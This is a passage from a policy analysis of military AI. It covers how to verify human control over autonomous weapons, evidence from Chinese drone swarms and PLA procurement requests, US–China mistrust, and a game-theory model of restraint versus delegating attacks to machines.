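Negotiators could also limit something observable instead of trying to verify human control. One precedent is SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which treated bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles differently from those that didn't. Satellite images can't show a bomber's orders, so the negotiators required the two types to have physical differences that were related to their function and observable by the other side.

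For autonomous weapons, countries might limit the size of a drone's warhead, the number of missiles on an uncrewed ship, or the number of drones that one launcher can release. They could also agree to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed aircraft and submarines. The Lima wording allows nuclear weapons on these craft so long as a person decides to use them. Inspectors could check a limit on launch tubes much as they checked missiles.

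Yang (2026) reports in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, has suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds and wants the United States and China to take it up. Scientists would define the thresholds. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel who spoke at the same Beijing event as Geiss, thought the two countries should lead in making the rules. A moratorium would be much easier to check if scientists chose thresholds that can be observed in tests, such as the number of drones flying together, rather than a software ability.

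A weapon's visible features are a poor guide to whether humans control it. A small drone with a small warhead may have no supervision, while a large uncrewed ship may have a full crew of operators on shore. Limits based on visible features would also restrict weapons that armies want for good reasons, and some would be easy to evade, since a country could keep its military stock within the limit and add warheads to commercial drones in a crisis. Large uncrewed warships and launchers for hundreds of drones are harder to improvise, so it would be more practical to start with limits on those. These limits would cap the damage a loss of control could do, but they would not show either side whether the other's operators were in control.

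## What Chinese weapons and purchases show about control in practice

Foreigners have to study Chinese drones through state television footage, manufacturers' claims and some of the PLA's purchase requests, because they cannot inspect the software. Far more of this evidence exists now than in 2020, when Kania found too little to judge what the PLA had fielded. Yet the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR) reached a similar conclusion about AI in the PLA generally, because outsiders lack systematic, reliable access to the necessary information.

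### An adviser for battalion commanders

The human role is clearest for software that advises officers. On 12 March 2026, Bo Huang and colleagues at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) published a paper on an AI agent for battalion headquarters in the Chinese journal *Command Control and Simulation*. According to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026), the agent uses large language models to filter out unimportant battlefield reports, piece together fragments from different sources, and show the commander where the main dangers are and what information is missing.

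So the agent advises commanders, and CW Pakistan does not mention any power to issue orders or release weapons. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* also describes a system "meant to assist human commanders".

Huang's team tested it in a simulated beach landing against five military experts, who had an average of twelve years' service and a background in amphibious warfare research. Headlines reported a 43% gain in speed, but the articles differ on what got faster. The Defense Post reported that the AI made decisions faster than experienced commanders. According to the text of CW Pakistan's article, the agent helped the command team act 43% faster than before, which would compare officers with and without the agent. That fits the design better, because the agent advises and makes no decisions of its own to time. Even then, the figure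 is ambiguous. Cutting the time by 43% would shorten a ten-minute decision to 5.7 minutes, while raising the speed by 43% would shorten it to about seven.

Neither version shows that the decisions were any better, and five experts in one scenario make a small test.

The agent's filtering matters more for human control than its speed. Under simulated jamming, the agent recalled vital data with over 90% accuracy, which CW Pakistan says the human commanders could not match. If two hundred vital reports reached a battalion during a landing, an agent with 90% recall would miss twenty of them. A commander who reads only what the agent shows keeps full authority over the decision but doesn't know those twenty reports exist. The agent's list of missing information might help by giving the commander a reason to ask questions, but it can only include gaps the agent detects.

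CW Pakistan also reports that the PLA has "deployed" the agent. Its evidence is that the developers have built the agent into a command platform that can support a battalion and have run a simulation, which sounds more like a prototype. Press coverage of this journal has also been wrong before. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post, which The Defense Post cites for the new results, used an earlier paper in the same journal to report that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, which makes one of the models, fell 11.5% in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the experiment showed no link between Baidu and the PLA.

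At least one Chinese AI program gives orders, but only to simulated troops. Jia Chenxing's team at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College gave an AI commander supreme authority in computer war games involving every branch of the PLA, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*. The college confines the program to a laboratory, so the PLA can study machine command without putting soldiers under it. NBR reports that PLA researchers think AI-enabled battlefield command is a long way off.

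### What makers say about who fires

The most explicit Chinese statement about who authorizes an attack concerns China's "robot wolves," four-legged robots that carry rifles. They joined infantry of the 76th Group Army in a drill that official media reported in July 2025, according to Defense Mirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves* (2025). After a wolf locks on to a target, it sends the information to its human controllers and holds fire until they give permission, according to Asia News Network's *China’s robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat*, which quotes the project manager. AFP's *Dogs of war* (2025) had called the same machines killer robots. The name fits because they are armed, but if the maker's account is right, a person still decides whether to shoot.

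The PLA gives up little by requiring human permission in this case, because the wolves fight alongside soldiers. Their controllers can be close by, and a robot that fired at the wrong person in a street battle might well hit a Chinese soldier. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, a study of the PLA's Western Theatre Command, reports that the ground forces emphasize "augmentation over autonomy" when they pair robots with troops. The study draws on official websites and social media accounts, so it is better evidence of how the PLA presents these exercises than of the orders operators would get in a war.

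Drone makers describe the human role quite differently. On 25 March 2026 state television showed Atlas, a swarm system from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026) lists launch, command and support vehicles, and says each launcher carries 48 fixed-wing drones. CETC claims that one person can control 96 drones. Its engineers told state television that the drones can complete their mission together even with "zero signal" and operate "without human controls", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). The institute thinks similar claims from China's civilian drone industry make the engineers' claims somewhat more credible. That seems generous, since the civilian firms are also advertising their products.

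The demonstration took place on a test range. According to Army Recognition's *China's new Atlas drone swarm system demonstrates how algorithm-driven warfare becomes operational*, the system scouted several similar-looking vehicles, identified the intended command vehicle, and launched drones that locked on in flight and hit it. One commentator, in We Are The Mighty's *China's Atlas system*, concluded that "No human picked the target."

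CCTV's 79-second film *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) can't establish whether an officer approved the target. Somebody presumably told the system to look for a command vehicle, and the system identified one before the launch, when an officer could easily have approved it. The shot list includes an operator, but the editors could easily have cut a five-second approval, or the operator may have had nothing to approve.

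NUDT has a larger swarm, which state television showed in January 2026. One soldier controlled more than 200 fixed-wing drones, each able to switch between scouting, acting as a decoy and striking. According to DroneXL (2026), the drones divide these roles among themselves through what the university calls autonomous negotiation, and the soldier orders the effects he wants instead of piloting aircraft.

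Drones that "negotiate" may only be dividing up targets that a person chose. In one common method, each drone calculates how much time and fuel a task would take, sends that figure to the others, and takes the task if its figure is the lowest. If an officer has marked two radars, this method determines which drone dives at which radar. If the drones' own classifiers can add targets to the list, the same method also assigns attacks on targets that no person chose, and an observer on the ground would see no difference between the two swarms.

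A soldier with 200 drones could hardly judge each attack separately, so he would more likely approve a group of targets or an area.

The swarms have not grown much larger since Kania's survey. CETC flew 119 fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and the air force held its swarm contest the year after. But manufacturers now show a whole operation from search to strike, launch the drones from trucks that an army could use in war, and talk openly about drones continuing to operate without a radio link. Infantry units train with armed robots. The PLA is probably closer to fielding swarms that could select their own targets than it was in 2020, although none of this footage shows that it has fielded them.

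### What the export brochures add

American officials have long relied on advertising as evidence. In November 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese firms were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. The best-known example is Ziyan's Blowfish A3, which NSCAI cited in 2021. The ASN-301, a loitering munition that Chinese makers have exhibited for years, fits Esper's description better. It homes in on radar signals without an operator picking the radar, and needs very little that anyone would call AI.

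The main place to see such weapons is the Zhuhai airshow, which was due to open on 7 December 2026. Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, calls it the only regular event where the public can look closely at Chinese military hardware, particularly export models. This year's exhibits include two large combat drones, the CH-7 and the CH-9 (nicknamed "all-around war fighter"). According to Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China’s biennial air show* (2026), the display is meant to impress a domestic audience and foreign governments as well as buyers.

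Buyers want drones that they can control and that keep working when an enemy jams them, so makers have a reason to advertise both control and autonomy. Aerospace Times Feihong advertises both for Hongshan, its system for managing mixed groups of drones, uncrewed vehicles and boats. *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) reports that the system's AI generates strike plans and that the company promises "effective control and traceability". The company planned to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometres away. It did not specify who approves an AI-generated plan or what "traceability" would record.

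Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told Liang that machines controlled by satellite must be able to decide for themselves, to compensate for delays in the link. This is a good argument for letting a drone steer itself, but a poor one for letting it choose targets. Even through a geostationary satellite, 36,000 kilometres up, a message and its reply take about half a second in total. That is too long when a drone is about to hit a pylon, but short enough for an officer deciding whether to destroy a building.

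Defense One wrote of a precision-strike system that the arms maker Norinco showed at Zhuhai in 2024 that such capabilities "blur the line between human oversight and machine execution". The publicity certainly blurs that line, but whether the weapon does depends on settings that exhibitors don't display.

### After the radio link fails

Jamming is a much bigger problem than delay. A jammer drowns out the operator's signal by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel, so a defender's jammer near the drone has an advantage over a distant operator. If a drone is 100 kilometres from its operator and 10 kilometres from an enemy jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal reaches it 100 times stronger than the operator's. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency can make up some of the difference, but the link tends to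 be worst near the target, where the operator would want a last look before an attack.

Designers have to decide in advance what the drone does next.

| After losing contact, the drone | Who chose the target? | Can a person still stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flies home or lands | It attacks nothing | No need |
| Circles until contact returns | An operator, later | Yes, once contact returns |
| Finishes an attack that an operator approved | The operator | No |
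| Flies to coordinates loaded before launch | A planner | No |
| Searches an area for a type of target | The drone | No |

CETC's claim that its drones complete the mission with no signal fits any of the last three rows, and only the last row describes an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. NUDT's claim is even vaguer. 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong drone swarm* reports that NUDT researcher Xiang Xiaojia described an anti-jamming algorithm that lets the drones keep operating without contact from an operator. DroneXL mentions only that a jammed drone can plan its own path, which might only mean that it can find its way home. In September 2026 China's delegate in Geneva said that some small autonomous weapons deactivate themselves when they lose their connection, which the Atlas drones do not do if they work as their engineers claim.

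Approving targets before launch would keep the choice with a person. This works well against a bridge or a fixed radar but fails against moving targets. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs 40 minutes to cover 100 kilometres, and a truck-mounted missile launcher can fire and drive off in much less time. An army that wants to destroy such launchers with slow drones, but cannot keep a link to the drones open, must either let them search for the launchers on their own or not attack the launchers.

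Militaries have ways to keep the link between operator and weapon. Russian and Ukrainian forces fly small drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. But most of these cables reach a few tens of kilometres at best, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Relay aircraft can pass signals over longer distances, but they can be shot down.

Any armed force that expects jamming, not just China's, will want weapons that work through it. A commander who prefers to approve every strike may still buy a drone that can strike without approval, because one that needs approval might be useless when jammed. Jamming also makes it harder to verify that an army intends to keep humans in control, because a cautious army could buy the same drone as a reckless one but let it finish a mission alone only as a backup.

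### What the PLA asks suppliers for

The PLA writes purchase requests for suppliers, so they are less staged than airshows. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown, draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick these out of a larger set of documents. The model translated each request, and the researchers read a large subset, checking the Chinese text of those they analysed. According to The Decoder, their later article in Foreign Affairs covers three years of requests and mentions trials of AI for unmanned combat vehicles.

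Most of the targeting requests are for finding, identifying and tracking surface ships, submarines by their sound, or camouflaged soldiers, for example. A few are for software to assess the damage after a strike. The PLA also wanted technology to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter and to improve how torpedoes home in on their targets. Both work after launch, when the crew may no longer be able to intervene. In another request, the PLA sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In a request about coordinating autonomous systems, it asked for feedback on "human or agent scheduling", which suggests that either a person or a program could assign the tasks, at least in simulation.

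The PLA asked for a library of algorithms to jam enemy communications, and for other algorithms to counter jamming of its own. It also wanted networks that could carry data within mixed swarms. So PLA buyers are trying both to keep communications links working and to operate without them. Chinese engineers are divided between the same two approaches.

The study describes no request that specifies human approval of an attack, a stop function, or a reliability test for a weapon. This does not show that the PLA doesn't care about them, because the researchers were not looking for such clauses and most of the items would not need any. Software that recognizes submarines from sonar recordings, for example, does not need a stop function. One would expect such clauses in requests for drones and other autonomous vehicles, but the researchers left most of these for later papers. They found no requests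 for major weapons and did not have access to classified requests. Others cannot easily search the documents for human approval, because the PLA's requests are no longer online and the researchers do not cite them individually.

PLA buyers can write exacting requirements. They asked for cameras to guard military bases that could track at least 350 vehicles at once, recognize a face turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97% accuracy, and make fewer than one erroneous capture in ten million. It would be useful if the PLA published similar figures for how often a drone may ignore a stop command or mistake a ferry for a warship.

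Even precise figures in a tender can mislead. To be 95% confident of an error rate below one in ten million, testers would need about 30 million trials without an error, and a base buying security cameras probably didn't intend to run them. Probasco and colleagues noticed that the requirements for these systems were strikingly similar, so the buyers may have copied them from a template or a vendor's catalogue. A clause requiring "human control" could enter a tender the same way, and it would be weak evidence of human control in practice unless someone tested for it on delivery.

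Most of the budgets are small, and many requests give the supplier three to six months, which leaves little time for the realistic testing that the Pentagon's directive requires of an autonomous weapon. But the researchers think many of these purchases are experiments, which can fail later tests without hurting anybody. They also repeat the argument that the PLA wants decision-support software because it distrusts its officers, though the requests contain no direct evidence of this. The requests show that the PLA is trying out AI for nearly every task that leads up to an attack. They don't show which trials succeeded or what the PLA adopted.

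### American counterparts

American publicity about military AI gives much the same picture as China's. In a US Air Force experiment, one AI system produced plans up to 90% faster than human planners, and the best system's plans were 97% viable, against 48% for the humans, according to Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners* (2026). The reported gains are larger than those from Huang's team, but they too come from an exercise in which the software only proposed plans. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes how instructors at the US Army's staff college have used a language model as a higher headquarters. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues for smaller American staffs built around AI agents, with people checking the recommendations, partly because China's strategy of disrupting American decision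 networks makes traditional, centralized staffs vulnerable. The United States has also spent about a billion dollars on Switchblade loitering munitions, and the American company Anduril has unveiled a drone that can carry out deadly strikes autonomously, according to The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones*. The American LRASM anti-ship missile can look for its target with less help from data links and satellite navigation, because its designers expected an enemy to jam both.

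Neither Anduril's announcement nor CETC's film makes clear whether an officer would have to approve a strike. But if American forces fielded Anduril's drone, the Pentagon's published directive would apply to it. Outsiders have only the engineers' statement that Atlas needs no signal, and the PLA has said nothing publicly about when a crew may operate it without one.

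## How beliefs about the other side feed an arms race

American planners can't tell whether a Chinese officer would have to approve a strike by an Atlas swarm, and Chinese planners don't know how American crews would use their drones in a war. Officials in each country cite their guesses about the other as reasons to build military AI faster or to refuse limits on it.

### China as a reason to refuse limits

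In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, wanted its Pentagon contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and would not put such limits in writing. According to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, justified this on 26 February by saying that the military had to be prepared for "what China is doing" and would never give a company a written promise that might leave it unable to defend the country.

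Michael also said that law and Pentagon policy already barred AI from making final targeting decisions without a person. That overstates the policy, because the Pentagon's directive allows autonomous weapons that pass its review. The claim also conflicts with his argument that China's conduct makes a written limit dangerous. If policy already ruled these weapons out, a written limit would give China no new advantage unless the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of changing its policy.

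In March, after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Michael described scenarios on a podcast. In one, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, American forces have 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may not be able to tell what to shoot at. Michael said Anthropic offered exceptions for that case and for drone swarms, but he refused because he couldn't predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

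These examples only weakly support refusing all limits, because both involve shooting down incoming weapons, and the Pentagon's directive already exempts operator-supervised defences of bases, ships and vehicles from senior review. Michael himself had made a similar point in February, telling reporters that existing regulations covered what to do if a swarm attacked a base faster than people could react, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

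Anthropic's chief executive did not reject the idea of a race either. Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. Michael Horowitz, an American specialist on these weapons, agreed about the limits of large language models and said the Pentagon was not using them this way or talking about doing so (ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*). If Horowitz is right, Michael was invoking China to defend an option that the Pentagon had no immediate plan to use.

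The Pentagon had already made speed a general policy. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth. He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't do quite what its users intend. He wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

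The "blockers" that Hegseth listed for removal include testing and certification but not "responsible AI", which Defense One (2026) counted among them. Testing and certification matter more for whether a weapon behaves predictably. A new board can waive requirements that aren't in statute. The directive on autonomous weapons is department policy, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, though Hegseth doesn't mention the directive.

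Hegseth writes of "adversaries" and never names China, but analysts have taken the word to mean China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), for example, describes the strategy's premise as the belief that whoever "learns and fields the fastest wins".

By the summer, the belief that China was willing to replace people with AI could appear in the American press as background fact. In *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Schogol (2026) reported commanders' assurances that AI would not replace people in the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The article's subtitle says that China and Russia "have no qualms" about replacing them.

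The case for adopting AI quickly doesn't depend on believing that the PLA will give up human control. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that most PLA writers wanted people to stay in command, and still advised the American military to increase its use of AI and autonomy. They expected the technology to make the PLA more effective whether or not officers kept control of it.

### What Chinese officials and scholars see

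On 11 March 2026 China's defence ministry made much the same accusation against the United States. A journalist had asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI and reports that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. According to Xinhua, Jiang criticised "unrestricted application of AI by the military" and "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", and opposed using a lead in AI to seek absolute military dominance. He also said that the dystopia in *The Terminator* could one day come true. Citizen Digital's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* led with that remark.

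Jiang went beyond the known facts of the dispute. The Pentagon had refused to promise a company that it would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but it had not announced that it intended to. American critics also go beyond the evidence when they treat China's failure to publish a rule as proof that it has none.

In Xinhua's English report, Jiang says that people must control all relevant weapons. In the Chinese text of his answer, on Tencent's news site, he says that military uses of AI should be *you ren zhudao*, or "led by people". This phrase is looser, because a general who chose the objective and let software choose the targets could claim to be leading.

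The day before Jiang spoke, a PLA spokesman presented China's defence spending plans for 2026. Guo Yuandan of the Global Times reported that the plans listed intelligentization as a priority for the first time, alongside mechanization and informatization. A Chinese military commentator told Guo that the PLA's work on intelligentization had only just begun.

Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, call Beijing's criticism hypocritical because the PLA is also developing AI-enabled warfare. The charge is fair if Jiang meant that armies should avoid such warfare, but less fair if he objected only to its unrestricted use. Morris and colleagues also found PLA writers who want commanders to act faster but insist on human control. Some of these writers warn of a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated or unexplained errors weaken the commander's authority and make people distrust AI-assisted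 decisions.

Chinese writers worry about American success at least as much as American recklessness. After air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the political scientist Zheng Yongnian, who advises Beijing, said the operation showed why China must move faster. He warned that China could repeat "historical mistakes" if it kept using AI mostly for entertainment and other civilian purposes, according to The Defense Post's *China Adviser Warns AI Gap With US After Khamenei Killing*.

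Chinese scholars expected this reaction before the war. In 2024 Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao of Shanghai International Studies University wrote that the American military's turn to AI would push other states to follow and would intensify great-power competition. They advised China to prepare its response. Another Chinese analysis that year, of the Pentagon's then-new AI strategy, predicted a worse arms race and drew lessons for the PLA's own programme. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026) cite more recent Chinese research that finds American AI strategy under Trump more confrontational and less concerned with governance.

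The two countries' arguments for speed therefore differ. American officials cite China's progress and its supposed lack of restraint, while Chinese calls for speed mostly cite what American forces can do. Proof that an American officer approved every strike on Iran would answer Jiang's complaint but would probably not reassure Zheng.

### When trust is worth the risk

A simple model shows when beliefs about restraint should matter. Two countries each choose whether to *restrain* themselves, by keeping a person in charge of each attack, or to *delegate* attacks to machines. The table gives invented payoffs for one country, and its rival's payoffs are the same.

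| | Rival restrains | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is best because neither side then has weapons that might attack the wrong target. Mutual delegation is worse for both because it creates that risk and could also lead to war in other ways. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a war, so minor clashes between major powers become more likely and may escalate. Some of the PLA writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample also thought that cheap robots would make war more likely.

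If a country thinks its rival will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint yields 4*p* points on average, and delegation yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, so *p* must be above two-thirds. The threshold is higher than one-half because trusting a rival that delegates loses 2 points, while mistrusting one that would have shown restraint loses only 1.

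If the payoff for delegating against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Delegating then yields more than restraint whether the rival restrains itself (5 against 4) or delegates (2 against 0). Both countries therefore delegate and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 each would get from mutual restraint. Even if a Chinese general showed the Americans every classified PLA regulation, their best choice would still be to delegate.

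Game theorists call the situation with the original payoffs an assurance game, in which evidence about the rival can change the best choice. NSCAI confused the two games in 2021 when it urged Russia and China to promise that only people would authorize nuclear weapons. It called the problem a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but reasoned that countries confident of each other's restraint would have less incentive to build risky systems themselves. That reasoning holds only in an assurance game. The difference matters because NSCAI admitted that nobody could verify the promises, and in a prisoner's dilemma even a verified promise would not be enough without a penalty for breaking it.

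Even in an assurance game, weak evidence may not be enough. Suppose an American planner starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that China would restrain itself. To raise that above two-thirds, the planner needs evidence that is more than twice as likely to come from a China that would restrain itself as from one that wouldn't.

A public promise may not meet that standard. If 90% of governments that would restrain themselves make the promise, but 60% of those that wouldn't also make it, hearing it raises the planner's estimate of the chance of restraint only to 60%. Delegation then still has a slightly higher expected payoff than restraint, 2.6 against 2.4. An authentic order to PLA units would be more informative. If 60% of restrained governments would disclose such an order, but only 15% of the others could produce one, the estimate rises to 80% and restraint has the higher payoff, 3.2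 against 2.8.

Jiang's answer was a promise of the weaker kind, since a government that didn't intend to restrain itself could have said the same thing. Other countries make this promise too. According to Yang, Robin Geiss of the UN's disarmament research institute said on 30 June 2026 that countries broadly agree on keeping human control over the use of force.

The rival is making the same calculation, so a public accusation can help cause the behavior it alleges. For example, a Chinese planner might think the United States is 70% likely to restrain itself, just enough to make China's own restraint worthwhile. Then a senior American official says that, because of China, the Pentagon will accept no written limits. If this lowers the planner's estimate to 60%, China's best choice becomes delegating control to the weapons. American intelligence eventually notices the change, which seems to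 confirm the official's original view of China.

### Which game the two countries are playing

How much trust helps depends on the weapon. It is useful for nuclear launches, because delegating the decision to a machine gains a country little if its rival keeps people in charge, and a false alarm could destroy both countries. An army will want to automate its defenses against missiles that arrive within seconds whatever its rival does, but automated defenses threaten the rival less than automated attacks would. The difficult cases are offensive weapons, such as drones that search for ships or missile launchers.

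For these weapons, much depends on how much speed an army gains by removing the person. The war with Iran is the best recent evidence. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets by 9 April, including about 1,000 on the first day, or one every 86 seconds. If people approved those strikes, as American commanders' assurances imply, most of the speed came from software that found and sorted targets, and removing the person would have added less speed than the headlines suggest.

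Human approval can become a formality. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the larger issue as how quickly armies are giving up deliberation for speed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think perfunctory approval is making "human-in-the-loop" a meaningless phrase. A country could then believe it was restraining itself while its rival saw it delegating decisions to machines.

Chinese military writers value speed. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) read more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in journals and newspapers linked to the PLA. Many of the writers wanted AI to make kill chains faster. Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote of "instant kills". Some writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's older sample thought AI would favour whoever strikes first. If they are right, delegating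 against a restrained rival might well be worth 5.

Losing control of a weapon also harms the army that owns it, whatever its rival does. The weapon may sink a friendly ship or start a fight that the leadership didn't want. If these failures lowered an army's payoff by 1.5 points, delegating in the prisoner's dilemma above would yield 3.5 points against a restrained rival and 0.5 against one that delegates. Restraint would then be the better choice for an army that thought its rival more than 50% likely to restrain itself, which would turn the dilemma into an assurance game.

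The Chinese engineers' complaints about bad data and immature testing standards suggest that Chinese specialists expect unreliable weapons to harm the side that uses them, though the complaints don't show that the PLA has a rule against delegating attacks. Amodei similarly argued that fully autonomous weapons would put American troops and civilians at risk. As the weapons become more reliable, that risk falls, and the assurance game can turn back into a prisoner's dilemma even if neither side's intentions change.

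Jamming also increases the gain from delegating, and probably makes it larger over the Taiwan Strait than it was over Iran. For now, an assurance game probably better describes the competition over most offensive weapons, because the machines still make serious mistakes and software can speed up an attack without removing the officer who approves it. Long-range drones that must operate through heavy jamming are the most likely exception.

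In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to assume an assurance game. According to AsiaOne, he said the understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", while insisting that American AI companies keep their lead. These positions are compatible if both countries lose by delegating decisions to machines, but would be much harder to reconcile if either expected a decisive advantage from it.

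Real armies also have more than two options. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that policymakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous. An army could build drones that normally wait for approval but can also attack without it, and keep the second mode switched off. If its rival delegated first, it could switch modes and lose less. If this raised the payoff for misplaced trust from 0 to 1, the threshold in the original game would fall from two-thirds to one-half. But the rival may notice the second mode and conclude that the army intends to use it.

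### How much mistrust is reasonable

American planners have good reasons to doubt China's restraint. Foreigners can't read the PLA's operational rules, and no independent body checks how units follow them. China has proposed to ban only weapons that have all five characteristics it lists, and in September 2026 it tried to loosen clauses on the duration and area of attacks. Wang and colleagues say the PLA literature they read pays little attention to escalation or to AI that acts outside human control, which they call potential blind spots. Planners are justified in asking for strong evidence of restraint, because wrongly trusting China could lose them a war, while wrongly mistrusting it may only waste money and make accidents more likely.

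The silence Wang and colleagues found is weaker support than it looks. Many of the Chinese authors Bresnick cites did worry about strategic stability. The authors Wang and colleagues studied also discuss bad data, backdoors and commanders who don't understand AI, all of which can cause a loss of control. Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles may not represent what the PLA does, and this applies to worries the articles leave out as much as to those they state.

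Officials mistrust China more than the evidence warrants when they treat missing information as knowledge of what China will do. NSCAI found little evidence of rigorous Chinese procedures, but that doesn't show that China would let machines decide. Most published PLA writing favours human command, and the Party has its own reasons to fear weapons it can't stop.

A Chinese analyst could also build a fairly strong case against the United States from public documents. Hegseth's strategy treats testing as a possible obstacle and accepts some risk of misbehaving AI in return for speed. The Pentagon turned down a supplier's limit on fully autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch urged governments meeting in Geneva that week to push back. The directive still requires human judgment, so the analyst would be wrong to conclude that the United States has abandoned it. But Americans would need to cite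 that published rule to prove this, and China has published no comparable rule for its own defenders to cite.

The difference between reasonable and exaggerated mistrust may not affect which weapons a country buys this year. In the original game, a planner should delegate whether they think China is 60% or 5% likely to restrain itself. But information about China's choice is worth much more to the planner who thinks 60%. Knowing for certain what China would do would raise that planner's expected payoff from 2.6 to 3.2. It would raise the other planner's only from 2.05 to 2.1, a twelfth as much. The first planner therefore has good reason to put money and political effort into talks, intelligence and exchanges of rules, while the second will see them as a waste of time and is unlikely to find out if the 5% estimate was wrong.
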